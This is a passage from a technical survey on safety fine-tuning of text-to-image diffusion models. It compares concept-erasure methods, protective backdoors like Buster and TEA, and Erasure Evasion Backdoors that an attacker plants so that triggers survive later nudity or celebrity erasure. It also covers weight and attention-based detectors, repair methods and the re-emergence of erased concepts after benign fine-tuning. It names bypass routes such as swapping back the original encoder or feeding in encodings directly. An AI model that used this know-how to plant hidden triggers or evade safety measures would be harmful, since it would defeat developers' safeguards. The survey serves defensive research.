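| Method | Others recognised, one person erased | Others recognised, five people erased |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% |
| UCE | 91% | 90% |
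| MACE | 91% | 90% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 34% |
| ESD | 84% | 77% |
| RECE | 71% | 20% |
| RECELER | 67% | 16% |

When erasing five people, the three methods that search for leftover routes also erased most of the other faces. ESD's 77% is less impressive than it seems, because the classifier still recognised one of the five supposedly erased people in 73% of the pictures. UCE's good result was partly due to the list of 1,000 celebrities that the researchers gave it to preserve. AdvUnlearn was also slower, taking seven hours even in a faster variant, compared with about one hour for ESD.

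An erasure method that works well on one kind of concept may not work well on another. When MACE erased a celebrity, the model could still draw other celebrities almost as well as before. But Han and Li found that after MACE erased nudity, the model failed to draw recognisable celebrities. They attribute such losses to the link between "nudity" and "human", which makes it hard to weaken one without the other. For a company that illustrates stories with people in them, this damage could matter more than a small rise in FID.

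### Giving the model something to draw instead

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what should take its place. The method that Kim and colleagues propose, PAIR, supplies a replacement. It generates nude pictures, has an image editor put clothes on the people, and keeps 1,000 pairs that otherwise look alike. The training target has the same form as ESD's, with the safe version in place of the empty prompt:

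$$\epsilon^*(\text{safe})-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(\text{unsafe})-\epsilon^*(\text{safe})\big]$$

PAIR trains an adapter with 0.05% as many weights as the model. The adapter starts from the parts of the model's weights that matter most for the unsafe pictures and least for their safe counterparts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ImageGuard found nudity in 2.7% of PAIR's images, compared with 8.0% of ESD's. PAIR's FID was 16.9, compared with 18.7 for ESD and 17.6 for the original model.

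Kim and colleagues also wanted to preserve each picture's layout, but this gain is harder to measure. Structural similarity between the original and erased pictures was almost the same for PAIR (75.1%) and ESD (74.6%). Fifty volunteers who compared four methods on 50 pictures favoured PAIR more clearly, choosing its results 49% of the time when random choice would give 25%. They were asked to put removal of nudity first and consistency second, so their preference may largely reflect more thorough erasure.

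Han and Li's method, ForceForget, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and training reinforces whatever scores highly. A classifier adds points for safe pictures and subtracts twice as many for pornographic ones. With that score alone, the model would learn to draw anything harmless and ignore the prompt. A second program therefore captions each picture and deletes the sexual words, and the model earns points if the picture matches the remaining caption. The model also earns points if the picture resembles a photograph of a clothed person.

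On all the I2P prompts, ForceForget reduced the count from 810 to 38, the lowest of the eleven erasure methods compared. A face classifier still recognised 91% of the celebrities the fine-tuned model drew. But the model's FID was 26.7, worse than ESD's 23.6 and the original model's 19.6, so ForceForget preserved pictures of people while somewhat reducing general image quality. The fine-tuning took about 12 GPU hours.

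### Newer models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Erasure methods often depend on the details of a model's design, so they don't automatically work on other models. Braun and colleagues couldn't get MACE, RECELER or AdvUnlearn to work even on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Han and Li adapted ForceForget to SDXL, but their adapter would need further changes to work on FLUX, which processes text and image together in a different kind of attention layer.

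Kim and colleagues tested ESD and PAIR on four models. The table gives the share of images in which they detected nudity.

| Model | Original | ESD | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.0% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 38.3% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| SDXL | 30.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 37.0% | 9.3% | 5.7% |

ESD removed about three quarters of the nudity on FLUX but only 40% on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 it worked well but made other images worse, raising FID from 23.6 to 32.5, while PAIR raised it only to 25.1.

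Braun and colleagues are more pessimistic about FLUX, concluding that erasure is less effective on it than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the 931 sexual prompts, NudeNet found 275 exposed body parts after ESD and 245 after UCE, compared with 197 and 83 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their conclusion is plausible for UCE, where FLUX's count was nearly three times as high. But they don't report a count for unaltered FLUX either. If unaltered FLUX produces more exposed body parts than unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD could have removed just as large a share on FLUX.

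*ScaleErasure* (2026) applied these methods to an autoregressive image model instead of a diffusion model. Before erasure, NudeNet detected 1,042 exposed body parts in the model's images. ESD-u reduced this to 296, RECE to 549 and UCE to 646. ScaleErasure's own method reduced it to 182, but it steers generation instead of changing the weights, so users can remove it.

### Is the knowledge gone?

Gandikota and colleagues say that ESD removes a concept permanently and that users can't get around this even if they have the weights. But the evidence is mixed on whether the model has lost the ability to draw the concept or only its usual way of producing it from a prompt.

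The best evidence for removal is that ESD affects more than the word it erases. The team erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", then prompted the models for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. ESD-u also reduces nudity on prompts that never mention it, and erasing one object harms others. A method that only blocked a word would have none of these effects. But the erased models still drew the tower about half as often as the original, so ESD clearly had not removed it completely.

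RECE provides the most direct evidence for blocking. After UCE, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. When Gong and colleagues gave the same edited model the encoding they had calculated, it generated nude figures again. UCE had changed only how cross-attention processes the prompt, leaving the layers that draw bodies intact. The experiment can't show whether the same is true of ESD-u, which changes most of the denoising network.

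Many image models can redraw a picture according to a prompt, and Han and Li used this to test more erasure methods. They gave the erased models one picture without nudity and asked for a naked person. The output contained nudity in 39% of cases for RECE, 13% for ESD and 9% for MACE. When they started from nude pictures, the figures rose to 71%, 88% and 92%, but some of that nudity may have survived from the input. The results from the picture without nudity are better evidence that the models can still generate it, although they all depend on that single image.

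Traces of an erased concept can return even before erasure finishes, as Braun and colleagues saw in the later stages of RECE and MACE. A stronger test is to fine-tune the erased model for another purpose and see whether the concept returns. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) argues that developers of these methods have mostly neglected this test.

UCE therefore seems to stop prompts from reaching the model's knowledge of unsafe images, while ESD-u probably weakens the knowledge itself without eliminating it. How much this difference matters depends on what users can do with the model. Blocking prompts well may be enough for a website that accepts only typed prompts. Someone who downloads the weights can try to get around the block by supplying a starting picture, feeding in an encoding directly or training the model further.

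## Buster: using a backdoor as a safeguard

Some erasure methods only stop unsafe prompts from taking effect, and a backdoor can do the same. *Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a backdoor for defence instead of attack. The developer plants a hidden rule whose trigger is the unsafe meaning of a prompt and whose target is a picture of a cat. Like Rickrolling the Artist, Buster changes only the text encoder.

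### From attack to safeguard

Struppek and colleagues suggested using a backdoor as a safeguard in the Rickrolling paper. They used words associated with nudity as triggers and mapped them to an empty string. Their sample images no longer showed nudity, but they gave no removal rate. A list of words can't cover every description that implies a naked person, and they warned that a prompt about taking a shower might still produce nudity.

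The same group then applied the idea to privacy in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2023). They used a person's name as the trigger and "a person" as the target, so that CLIP no longer connected the name with the face. They describe this as unlearning, for cases where someone withdraws consent to the use of their data.

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts protective backdoors in shared personalisation files. In textual inversion, a creator trains one new "word" from a few photographs, and users add the small file containing it to their own copy of Stable Diffusion. The creator of a word for the Eiffel Tower could make "on fire" a trigger, so that anyone trying to fake a picture of the burning tower gets a red teapot instead. Human inspectors checked pictures made with four such files, each with one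 censored word or phrase. The forbidden content was absent from 99% to 100% of the pictures made with backdoored files, compared with 2% to 23% of those made with ordinary files.

People can get around concept erasure by downloading an unaltered base model. Protecting the shared file avoids this weakness if the file contains something the base model can't generate, because people still need the creator's file. The Eiffel Tower is a poor example, because Stable Diffusion can already generate it. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, uses Intempo, a Spanish building that the model can't generate. Even then, the protection fails against someone who has photographs of the building and can train a new word for it.

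The file also has little room for backdoors. With three triggers, the target pictures began to merge, and an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot. *THEMIS* extends the protection to synonyms such as "burning". The 2023 paper left censoring a whole area of meaning to future work. Buster attempts this in the text encoder, which has far more capacity than the file.

### How Buster redirects a prompt

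Zhao and colleagues took unsafe prompts from I2P and from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic posts. They used 80% for training and kept the rest for testing. Because these prompts cover only some of the ways to describe a harmful scene, a program generates more examples with similar meanings. Each example $y$ is a table of scores for possible words, which the program adjusts repeatedly:

$$y_{n+1}=y_n-\eta\nabla E(y_n)+\text{noise},\qquad E(y)=-\sum_j\cos\big(T(y),\,T(x_j)\big)$$

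Here $T$ is the original encoder, the $x_j$ are the collected prompts and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step moves the example closer in meaning to the known unsafe prompts, while the noise adds variety. The resulting examples don't have to be readable sentences, because they serve only as training input for the encoder.

The team also used ChatGPT to write prompts that share words but differ in meaning. For example, a request for a naked man running in a park is unsafe, while a notice forbidding people to run there without clothes is harmless. These examples discourage the encoder from reacting to the word "naked" alone.

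Training then follows the Rickrolling method, with unsafe prompts in place of prompts that contain a trigger character. It keeps the encodings of harmless prompts close to the originals and pulls those of unsafe prompts towards the encoding of a target prompt, "A photo of a cute cat". When a user enters an unsafe prompt, the denoising network therefore receives an encoding close to the target's and generates an image of a cat.

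The image sometimes keeps part of the scene in the prompt. A prompt for undressed people reading in a library produced a cat in a library, and one for three naked runners produced three running cats. Developers can also choose a different target for each kind of harm, so the animal or object shows which category the prompt fell into.

The paper's abstract gives the fine-tuning time as five minutes, while its technical details give 45 seconds for 400 steps on one graphics processor. Both are much shorter than the roughly one hour ESD needs to change the denoising network.

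### How much Buster removes

The table compares Buster with other safeguards on I2P's sexual prompts. The removal rate is the reduction in images flagged by NudeNet or Q16, compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns report results on ordinary photo captions.

| Safeguard | Removal, NudeNet | Removal, Q16 | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.65 | 17.04 |
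| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 65.4% | 25.0% | 23.68 | 16.05 |
| Safety Checker | 78.9% | 40.6% | 24.50 | 17.78 |
| SafeGen | 15.4% | 30.6% | 24.65 | 17.52 |
| SLD, which steers generation, at full strength | 86.4% | 70.4% | 22.83 | 29.74 |
| ESD | 88.6% | 75.0% | 23.41 | 16.19 |
| Buster | 92.1% | 95.4% | 24.13 | 17.86 |

Buster removed the most by both measures, though its lead over ESD on nudity was small. It had an advantage because it had trained on other prompts from the same collection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test prompts were very similar.

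The Buster paper also reports 100% removal on the 4chan prompts, but that result seems to depend on very few images. Every method's nudity removal rate on that set is a multiple of one seventh, so the unprotected model probably produced only seven nude images. In another of the paper's tests, NudeNet still found nudity in 1.6% of Buster's images from the original 4chan prompts, compared with 7.0% without Buster.

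A separate collection called NSFW-363, with 33 prompts in each category, gives a better idea of how Buster handles unfamiliar requests.

| Category | Removal on I2P | Removal on NSFW-363 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 95.4% | 87.9% |
| Hate | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Harassment | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Violence | 93.6% | 81.8% |
| Self-harm | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| Shocking | 97.4% | 87.9% |
| Illegal activity | 91.2% | 78.8% |

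Removal fell in every category but stayed fairly high. However, a developer releasing a single model would need one encoder that handles all seven categories. The team trained a separate encoder for each, so these results don't show how well a single encoder would work.

The encoders also lost some of their general ability. The original encoder labelled 69.8% of a set of photographs correctly, compared with 59.8% to 64.9% for the seven I2P encoders. The Rickrolling backdoors hardly affected this score, so redirecting a whole area of meaning appears to disturb an encoder more than adding one odd character as a trigger. The loss barely shows in Buster's FID, which is only slightly worse than the original model's.

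### TEA: making unsafe prompts look safe

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tunes only the text encoder, but describes the task as aligning unsafe prompts with safe ones. A language model wrote 50 prompts describing nudity and five safe counterparts for each. For example, it paired "Topless woman in garden" with a woman in a summer dress in a garden.

A small network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the encodings of unsafe prompts from those of safe ones. The text encoder trains against it, adjusting the unsafe encodings until the discriminator classifies them as safe. A second loss term keeps the safe encodings close to their original values.

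The reasoning behind TEA is an upper limit on how often unsafe prompts can still succeed:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}}\le R_{\text{safe}}+\tfrac12\,d$$

Each $R$ is the probability that a prompt of that kind produces nudity. The distance $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of encoding, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If safe prompts produced nudity 1% of the time and $d$ were 0.1, unsafe prompts would produce it at most 6% of the time. This limit applies to the average over a particular population of prompts, so a single carefully constructed prompt could still exceed it.

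In tests on three sets of prompts designed to bypass safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 92.6% of the time on average. The figure was 32.6% with ESD, 1.4% with AdvUnlearn and 1.1% with TEA. AdvUnlearn took about 15 hours to train and TEA about five seconds. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72 with TEA and to 29.17 with AdvUnlearn.

TEA also works on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the average from 42.8% to 7.5%. Putting two of that model's altered encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training cut the average there from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining detections were mistakes in which NudeNet flagged clothed people. LlavaGuard, which judges the whole picture, found sexual content in 16.5% of images on the hardest set and in less than 1% on the other two.

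Lists of forbidden words fall short partly because neighbouring words still carry some of a concept's meaning. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that named the concept, one attack's success rate rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. MACE's first step addresses this problem.

The team didn't compare TEA with Buster, and the two papers use different prompts and measures of success, so their results don't show which method is better.

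### Is this different from concept erasure?

Buster and UCE can both be described in terms of a trigger and a target. In UCE, for example, the trigger is "nudity" and the target is a blank prompt, so the model treats the first like the second. The two methods change different parts of the model, but both send an unsafe request to a chosen harmless result.

TEA has a trigger but no fixed target. Farashah and colleagues say the safe prompts only define what counts as safe and don't serve as replacements. To check, they used safe prompts that left out the unsafe word without adding a dress or robe. The average attack success rate rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%, so the erasure didn't depend on a particular substitute.

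ESD-u is least like a backdoor, because it reduces nudity even on prompts that never mention it and so doesn't need a trigger. Buster and TEA leave the denoising network able to draw nude figures, so a protective backdoor can block a concept but doesn't erase it from the model.

A protective backdoor still works if the developer announces it, so secrecy doesn't make it a separate category. If its target is obvious, such as a cat, users can easily notice when it has been triggered and try another prompt, as they could after a refusal.

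### Rewordings, swapped encoders and harmless prompts

A trigger based on meaning should catch reworded requests. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the 4chan prompts, producing some versions that were still unsafe and others that were harmless. For the unsafe versions, Q16 flagged 21.1% of the original model's images and none of Buster's, while NudeNet flagged 9.6% of the original model's images and 1.2% of Buster's.

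Buster also seems to block some legitimate requests. The CLIP score for the harmless versions fell from 19.54 to 18.02, about a quarter of the drop for the unsafe versions, so some of the harmless ones probably produced cats too. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

Buster also removed 92.5% to 95.6% of nudity when four attack programs altered the prompts, compared with 85.0% to 89.0% for ESD. The paper doesn't specify whether the programs searched for weaknesses in Buster's own encoder or reused prompts that worked on the original. Farashah and colleagues ran a clearer test, in which the attacker used full access to the model's weights to search for prompts. TEA had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared.

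Neither paper tests what happens when a user puts the original encoder back, but both methods leave the rest of the model unchanged, so the swap would restore the original model exactly. In Buster's case, the user would have Stable Diffusion 1.4 with OpenAI's public CLIP encoder and no safety filter, which was the unprotected model in its experiments.

Zhao and colleagues argue that Buster still works when someone downloads a model and disables its filter, but it fails if that person also replaces the encoder, which requires no training. Both papers exclude attackers who retrain the model, and Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to relearning for future work.

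Buster is more secure on a company's server, where users can't swap the encoder. But the company could also use a prompt filter, which would let it explain a refusal instead of returning an unexpected image, such as a cat.

Both methods also miss harmful images that don't start with a harmful prompt, and neither paper measured these cases. A backdoor trigger in the starting noise never passes through the text encoder. In image editing, the harm may come from the uploaded picture even if the prompt is harmless. *GuardDoor* (2025) aims to prevent unauthorised editing by putting a protective backdoor in the image encoder. Owners have a trigger added to their pictures before publishing them, and attempts to edit those pictures produce meaningless output. This works only with models whose providers take part. *PersGuard* (2025) places a backdoor in the base model, so that someone who briefly fine-tunes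 it on protected pictures gets a preset image instead.

Buster could make things worse if the denoising network already contains a backdoor. It redirects blocked requests to the prompt "A photo of a cute cat", which is almost the same as the prompt that produced hateful memes in the poisoned models. In a model poisoned this way, every blocked request might produce a hateful meme, so a developer should check what the model generates from the target prompt before using it.

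## Erasure Evasion Backdoors: does safety fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Buster changes only the text encoder, so it leaves any backdoor in the denoising network untouched. Other safety methods change the denoising network, so they might remove a backdoor there. In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (ICML 2026), Braun and colleagues tested this with six concept erasure methods. They call their backdoors Erasure Evasion Backdoors because each one links a trigger to a concept that someone is likely to erase later.

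In the erasure evasion scenario, an attacker plants a backdoor in an open model and publishes the model. A well-meaning third party then downloads it, erases a concept such as nudity, and releases the result as safe. If the backdoor's trigger still produces the concept, the erasure has blocked only ordinary prompts for it.

The attacker has to guess in advance what the third party will erase. Nudity is an easy guess because many developers remove it. The erasure of a particular celebrity is much harder to predict, so the celebrity results below are better evidence about how erasure works than about a likely attack.

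### Four places to hide the link

Braun and colleagues planted links in four parts of the system, each in a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the first attack, the attacker only publishes mislabelled pictures and waits for someone to train on them. The second changes the text encoder, as Rickrolling the Artist does, and the third changes the cross-attention weights, as EvilEdit does. The fourth, the team's own attack, spreads the link through all the layers of the denoising network.

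Before any erasure, each link produced the chosen celebrity in at least 74% of triggered images. The three attacks on the weights had little effect on ordinary pictures, and FID stayed within one point of the clean model's 39.8. Training on poisoned data did more harm. A face classifier recognised other celebrities in only 77% of the poisoned model's pictures, compared with 92% of the clean model's, although the poisoned model's FID was slightly better.

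The training-data test is a small-scale version of the threat. To limit the computing needed, the team poisoned a set of pictures used for fine-tuning rather than the much larger collection used to train a model from scratch. They expect that poisoning the larger collection would create stronger links, but they didn't test this.

### Celebrities and objects

For each of ten celebrities, the team erased the person from a clean model and from the tampered ones. They then generated 250 images with the person's name in the prompt and 250 with the trigger in its place. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased person in the triggered images. On clean models, the trigger never produced the person.

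| Erasure method | Link in training data | Link in text encoder | Link in cross-attention | Link in whole denoising network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| UCE | 37.8% | under 1% | 68.9% | 82.5% |
| ESD | 20.8% | under 1% | 15.6% | 55.0% |
| MACE | 43.7% | under 10% | under 5% | 49.2% |
| RECE | 80.2% | under 1% | under 1% | 79.7% |
| RECELER | 36.3% | under 1% | under 1% | 19.0% |
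| AdvUnlearn | under 1% | 44.1% | 7.7% | 57.1% |

The whole-network link survived all six methods to some degree. After UCE, the trigger still produced the celebrity in 82.5% of images, while the celebrity's name did so in only 2.1%. A developer who tested only the name would conclude that the erasure had worked.

RECELER resisted the whole-network link best but, as usual, degraded pictures of other people. AdvUnlearn removed the training-data link almost completely but left two of the four links working about half the time.

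The object tests gave similar results. The classifier chose among ten kinds of object, such as birds and ships, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. With the whole-network link, the erased object appeared in 71.6% of triggered images on average, ranging from 34.9% after RECELER to 94.4% after RECE. The text-encoder link did better than chance only against AdvUnlearn, where it reached 82.8%. The cross-attention link survived MACE in 74.4% of images, although MACE had removed the same kind of link for celebrities.

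### Nudity

To test whether the models still generated nudity, Braun and colleagues added the trigger to the start of 931 sexual prompts from I2P and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the images. The second column gives the count for models that had not been tampered with before erasure.

| Erasure method | No tampering | Training data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
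| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| RECELER | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |
| Average | 72 | 156 | 104 | 235 | 503 |

With the whole-network link, the average count rose sevenfold, from 72 to 503, but the outcomes varied widely. UCE, ESD and RECE all ended above 800, and RECE's count rose almost sixteenfold. AdvUnlearn's count more than doubled, from 18 to 38, but the model was still far safer than the others.

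These prompts already asked for sexual content, so the trigger worked much like an extra word meaning "nudity". That can push the count above the original model's. The tampered UCE model's count was 897, while Gong's and Han's teams found 646 and 810 for the original model on the full I2P set, which has about five times as many prompts.

The experiment therefore measures how well a trigger restores access for someone who wants such images, not how often an innocent prompt that happened to contain the trigger would produce a nude picture. The trigger was also a meaningless string of letters, which nobody would type by accident.

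Tampering was followed by a lower count in five of the 24 combinations. The largest drops were from 197 to 126 for ESD and from 18 to 2 for AdvUnlearn, both with poisoned training data, and from 34 to 7 for RECELER with the text-encoder link. The other two, from 34 to 29 and from 45 to 43, are small enough to be chance. Braun and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. The poisoned models had a long round of extra training, mostly on ordinary pictures, which may itself have made nudity rarer. A trigger that has lost its meaning might also act as clutter at the start of the prompt.

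### Why some links survive

Whether a backdoor survives erasure depends largely on where the link between trigger and celebrity sits relative to the part of the model that the erasure method changes. A backdoor in the text encoder gives the trigger nearly the same encoding as the celebrity's name. Most erasure methods change how the denoising network responds to that encoding, so they disable both the name and the trigger. AdvUnlearn instead changes the encoder and leaves the denoising network able to draw the person. If its search misses the trigger, the trigger can still make the network do so.

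A backdoor planted in the cross-attention layers can survive UCE in a similar way. UCE redirects the encoding of the erased name, but the trigger has a different encoding, and the edited weights can still turn it into the keys and values that produce the erased person. Braun and colleagues conclude that an attack does disproportionately well when it changes the same kind of component as the erasure method.

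The RECE results are the clearest evidence that erasure blocks a backdoor only in the parts of the network it searches. On nudity, RECE's search for leftover encodings apparently blocked the cross-attention link, since the count was 52 with and without tampering. The count rose to 819 with the whole-network link, which also runs through layers that the search doesn't examine. RECELER's search compares the predictions of the entire denoising network, which may be why RECELER worked better against this link.

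Location doesn't explain every result. ESD normally erases nudity by training all of the denoising network except cross-attention, yet the cross-attention link raised ESD's count from 197 to 765. The low learning rate in this test may be partly responsible. Location also doesn't explain why MACE removed the cross-attention link for celebrities but not for objects.

A hidden link to a concept is useful only if the model can still generate that concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that erasure only interferes with the guidance that steers a model towards a concept. A trigger could then still use the model's remaining ability to generate it. Removing that ability is also harder than blocking a word. Farashah and colleagues cite evidence that visual attributes depend on a few components of the text encoder but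 are spread widely across the denoising network.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (November 2026) looked for an erased model's remaining ability to generate the concept, without using a backdoor. They compared the original model with its erased copy using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. They picked out a few dozen features whose response to the concept had weakened. While the erased model was generating a picture, they added the original model's response for those features back in, without changing the prompt or the weights.

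This intervention produced nudity in 59% of images after UCE and 77% after MACE, while adding random features instead produced it in 5% and 0%, respectively. Cats returned in 76% of images after UCE but only 10% after ESD-u, which fits the idea that ESD-u weakens the model's ability to generate the concept. Most of the tested artistic styles hardly returned.

These recovery rates may overstate how much the erased models had kept. The added signal came from the original model, so it could have supplied some of the missing information. The detector also accepted some pictures that contained only a texture or part of the object. For each case, Shi and colleagues reported the better result from two ways of selecting layers. Their experiment is good evidence that an erased model can still respond to a concept, but weaker evidence that it stores a complete copy.

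Braun and colleagues didn't test SafeGen or the preference-based methods, which learn from images instead of words, so their study doesn't show whether image-based training is safer or equally weak. They suggest that a backdoor might lead to harmful images outside the range that the training covered.

### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX

The celebrity experiment gave similar results on Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the whole-network link, the erased person reappeared in 86.8% of triggered images after UCE, 71.3% after ESD and 91.2% after RECE. The text-encoder link almost never worked.

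FLUX is a better test of newer designs because its denoising network is a transformer instead of a U-Net. Braun and colleagues tried three of the links on FLUX, leaving out poisoned training data, and erased nudity with ESD and UCE. The whole-network link raised the count from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE. The cross-attention link raised it to 377 after ESD and 354 after UCE. The text-encoder link had almost no effect.

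The FLUX result shows that this kind of trigger works on a newer model. It is weaker evidence that the trigger survives erasure, because the erasure may have had little effect. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested both erasure methods, ESD and UCE, on FLUX without a backdoor. On the same 931 prompts, NudeNet flagged 20.2% of the original model's images, 17.6% after ESD and 18.7% after UCE. If the erasures in the backdoor study were equally weak, those models could still generate nudity from ordinary prompts without the trigger.

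Kim and colleagues had much better results with ESD on FLUX, so the outcome may depend on how researchers adapt the method to the new architecture. Grebe and colleagues propose GEM, which trains the model towards a safe prediction and away from the unsafe one at several neighbouring denoising steps. It cut the flagged share to 6.8%. They haven't tested it against backdoors, and they describe surviving triggers as an open threat to models of this type. Repeating the backdoor experiment with GEM would be more informative, because the trigger would have a substantial erasure to undo.

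### Looking for signs of tampering

One remedy is to compare a suspect model's weights with those of a clean copy. Braun and colleagues did this with WeightWatcher, a program that summarises statistical properties of each layer. The cross-attention link was easy to see because the attack rewrites those weights in a single large edit. The text-encoder and whole-network links were harder to see because training had changed the weights gradually.

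This comparison, like Chen and Zhu's drift score, is mainly useful for a fine-tuned model, since a developer could otherwise just use the clean copy. But harmless fine-tuning also changes weights gradually, so it could look much like the two links that were hardest to detect.

Unusually poor erasure may be another warning sign of a backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD normally reduced recognition of the named celebrity to 13.4%. When the text encoder contained a backdoor, prompts with the name still produced the celebrity in 56% of images, even though the trigger had stopped working. The whole-network link raised recognition after RECE from 0.4% to 34.0%. A developer could notice this without knowing the trigger, but would need results from a comparable clean model. The sign is also unreliable, because ESD erased the name better than usual when the whole-network link was present.

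### Monitoring prompts and repairing the model

A service can also monitor the model's internal activity during use. Braun and colleagues applied T2IShield, which detects unusual attention patterns, to the whole-network link in the celebrity experiment. It separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.90, meaning it would give a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random clean one about 90% of the time.

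T2IShield may not do as well on other backdoors. In September 2026, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reported AUCs of 0.74 to 0.86 for it on five others. The paper's own detector scored between 0.97 and 0.99. It learns from harmless prompts how the attention, the partly generated image and the predicted noise normally change between steps, then flags departures from that pattern. The detector also reached 0.93 against a text-encoder backdoor on Stable Diffusion 3.5, another transformer model. Nobody has yet reported how the detector performs on an Erasure Evasion Backdoor.

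The newer detector can also help find the trigger. It replaces each word of a suspicious prompt with words that carry little meaning and checks whether the prompt then looks normal. In tests with four kinds of trigger, it identified every part of the trigger in 89% to 99% of triggered prompts. The detector needs full access to the model and can find the trigger only after somebody has used it.

Once developers know the trigger, they might try to erase it like an ordinary concept. In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) found that this works poorly. They used ESD on two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had people inspect the images from 100 triggered prompts. One backdoor stamped a patch on the picture, and only 20% of images were free of it after erasure. The other turned pictures black and white, and 59% came out normal after erasure.

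Their own repair method, SKD-CAG, which uses the model's response to the clean prompt as its target, did much better. One version removed the patch from 98% of images and the black-and-white style from 93%, and another removed them from 100% and 85%.

A similar repair might work on an erased model, because the prompt without the trigger should already produce a safe picture, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues didn't test this. Repairing one trigger may not be enough. When Braun and colleagues linked three triggers to the same celebrity, all three survived every erasure method to some extent. A developer who found and repaired only one could easily believe the model was clean.

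### Planting test backdoors

Developers can use the attack to test an erasure method before they rely on it. They plant a backdoor in a clean model, erase the concept, and check whether the trigger still works. Braun and colleagues recommend this because erasure often stops ordinary prompts from producing a concept but leaves a hidden trigger working. Unlike monitoring, the test doesn't require finding an unknown trigger. However, it only assesses the erasure method and can't reveal whether a downloaded model contains someone else's backdoor.

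The test result depends heavily on where the backdoor is placed. RECE would have passed the nudity test easily with a link in cross-attention, because the count didn't change, but would have failed badly with a link through the whole network. A developer should therefore test several locations, including at least one outside the part that the erasure method changes.

Developers should also use the test to decide when to stop erasing, because the trigger can still work after the concept's name no longer does. In a closer analysis of three celebrities, RECELER had completely disabled the name after 30 training steps, but the whole-network trigger still worked about half the time. Further training weakened the trigger, but recognition of other celebrities fell below 80%.

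## Re-emergence: when later fine-tuning brings unsafe images back

Safety fine-tuning can fail even when no attacker has planted an Erasure Evasion Backdoor beforehand. For example, a developer removes nudity from a model and releases it, but after a user fine-tunes it on harmless cartoons, the model can start drawing nude figures again. *Erased but Recoverable* uses the term "erasure persistence" for how well concept erasure holds after someone fine-tunes the model again for another purpose.

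### Harmless cartoons, unsafe results

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using either ESD or SDD (safe self-distillation). SDD trains the model to respond to an unsafe prompt as it would to an empty one. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on three sets of anime-style pictures: Pokémon characters, Naruto characters, and drawings from the art-sharing site Danbooru. The team checked the pictures by hand for exposed body parts and kept harmful words out of the captions.

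The table gives the share of images with exposed body parts when the prompts asked for or hinted at nudity. The labels show whether the team trained the whole model or an adapter.

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, whole model | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, adapter | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
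| SDD, whole model | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

The first row is a control. Fine-tuning on the cartoons slightly reduced nudity in the unaltered model, so it brought nudity back in the erased models by undoing the erasure rather than by training them to draw it.

Nudity returned most after fine-tuning on Danbooru and least after Pokémon. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the sets' similarity to unsafe images. Danbooru's pictures were close to the border between safe and unsafe, and the three sets differ in how often they show people. With only three sets, other differences may also have contributed. The order was less clear for a separate group of harmful prompts, whose images were judged with the Q16 classifier. The share judged harmful rose from 47% to between 61% and 73% for the whole-model version of ESD. With adapters, Naruto led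 to slightly more harmful images than Danbooru. These figures combine several harmful subjects, so they don't measure the return of violence separately.

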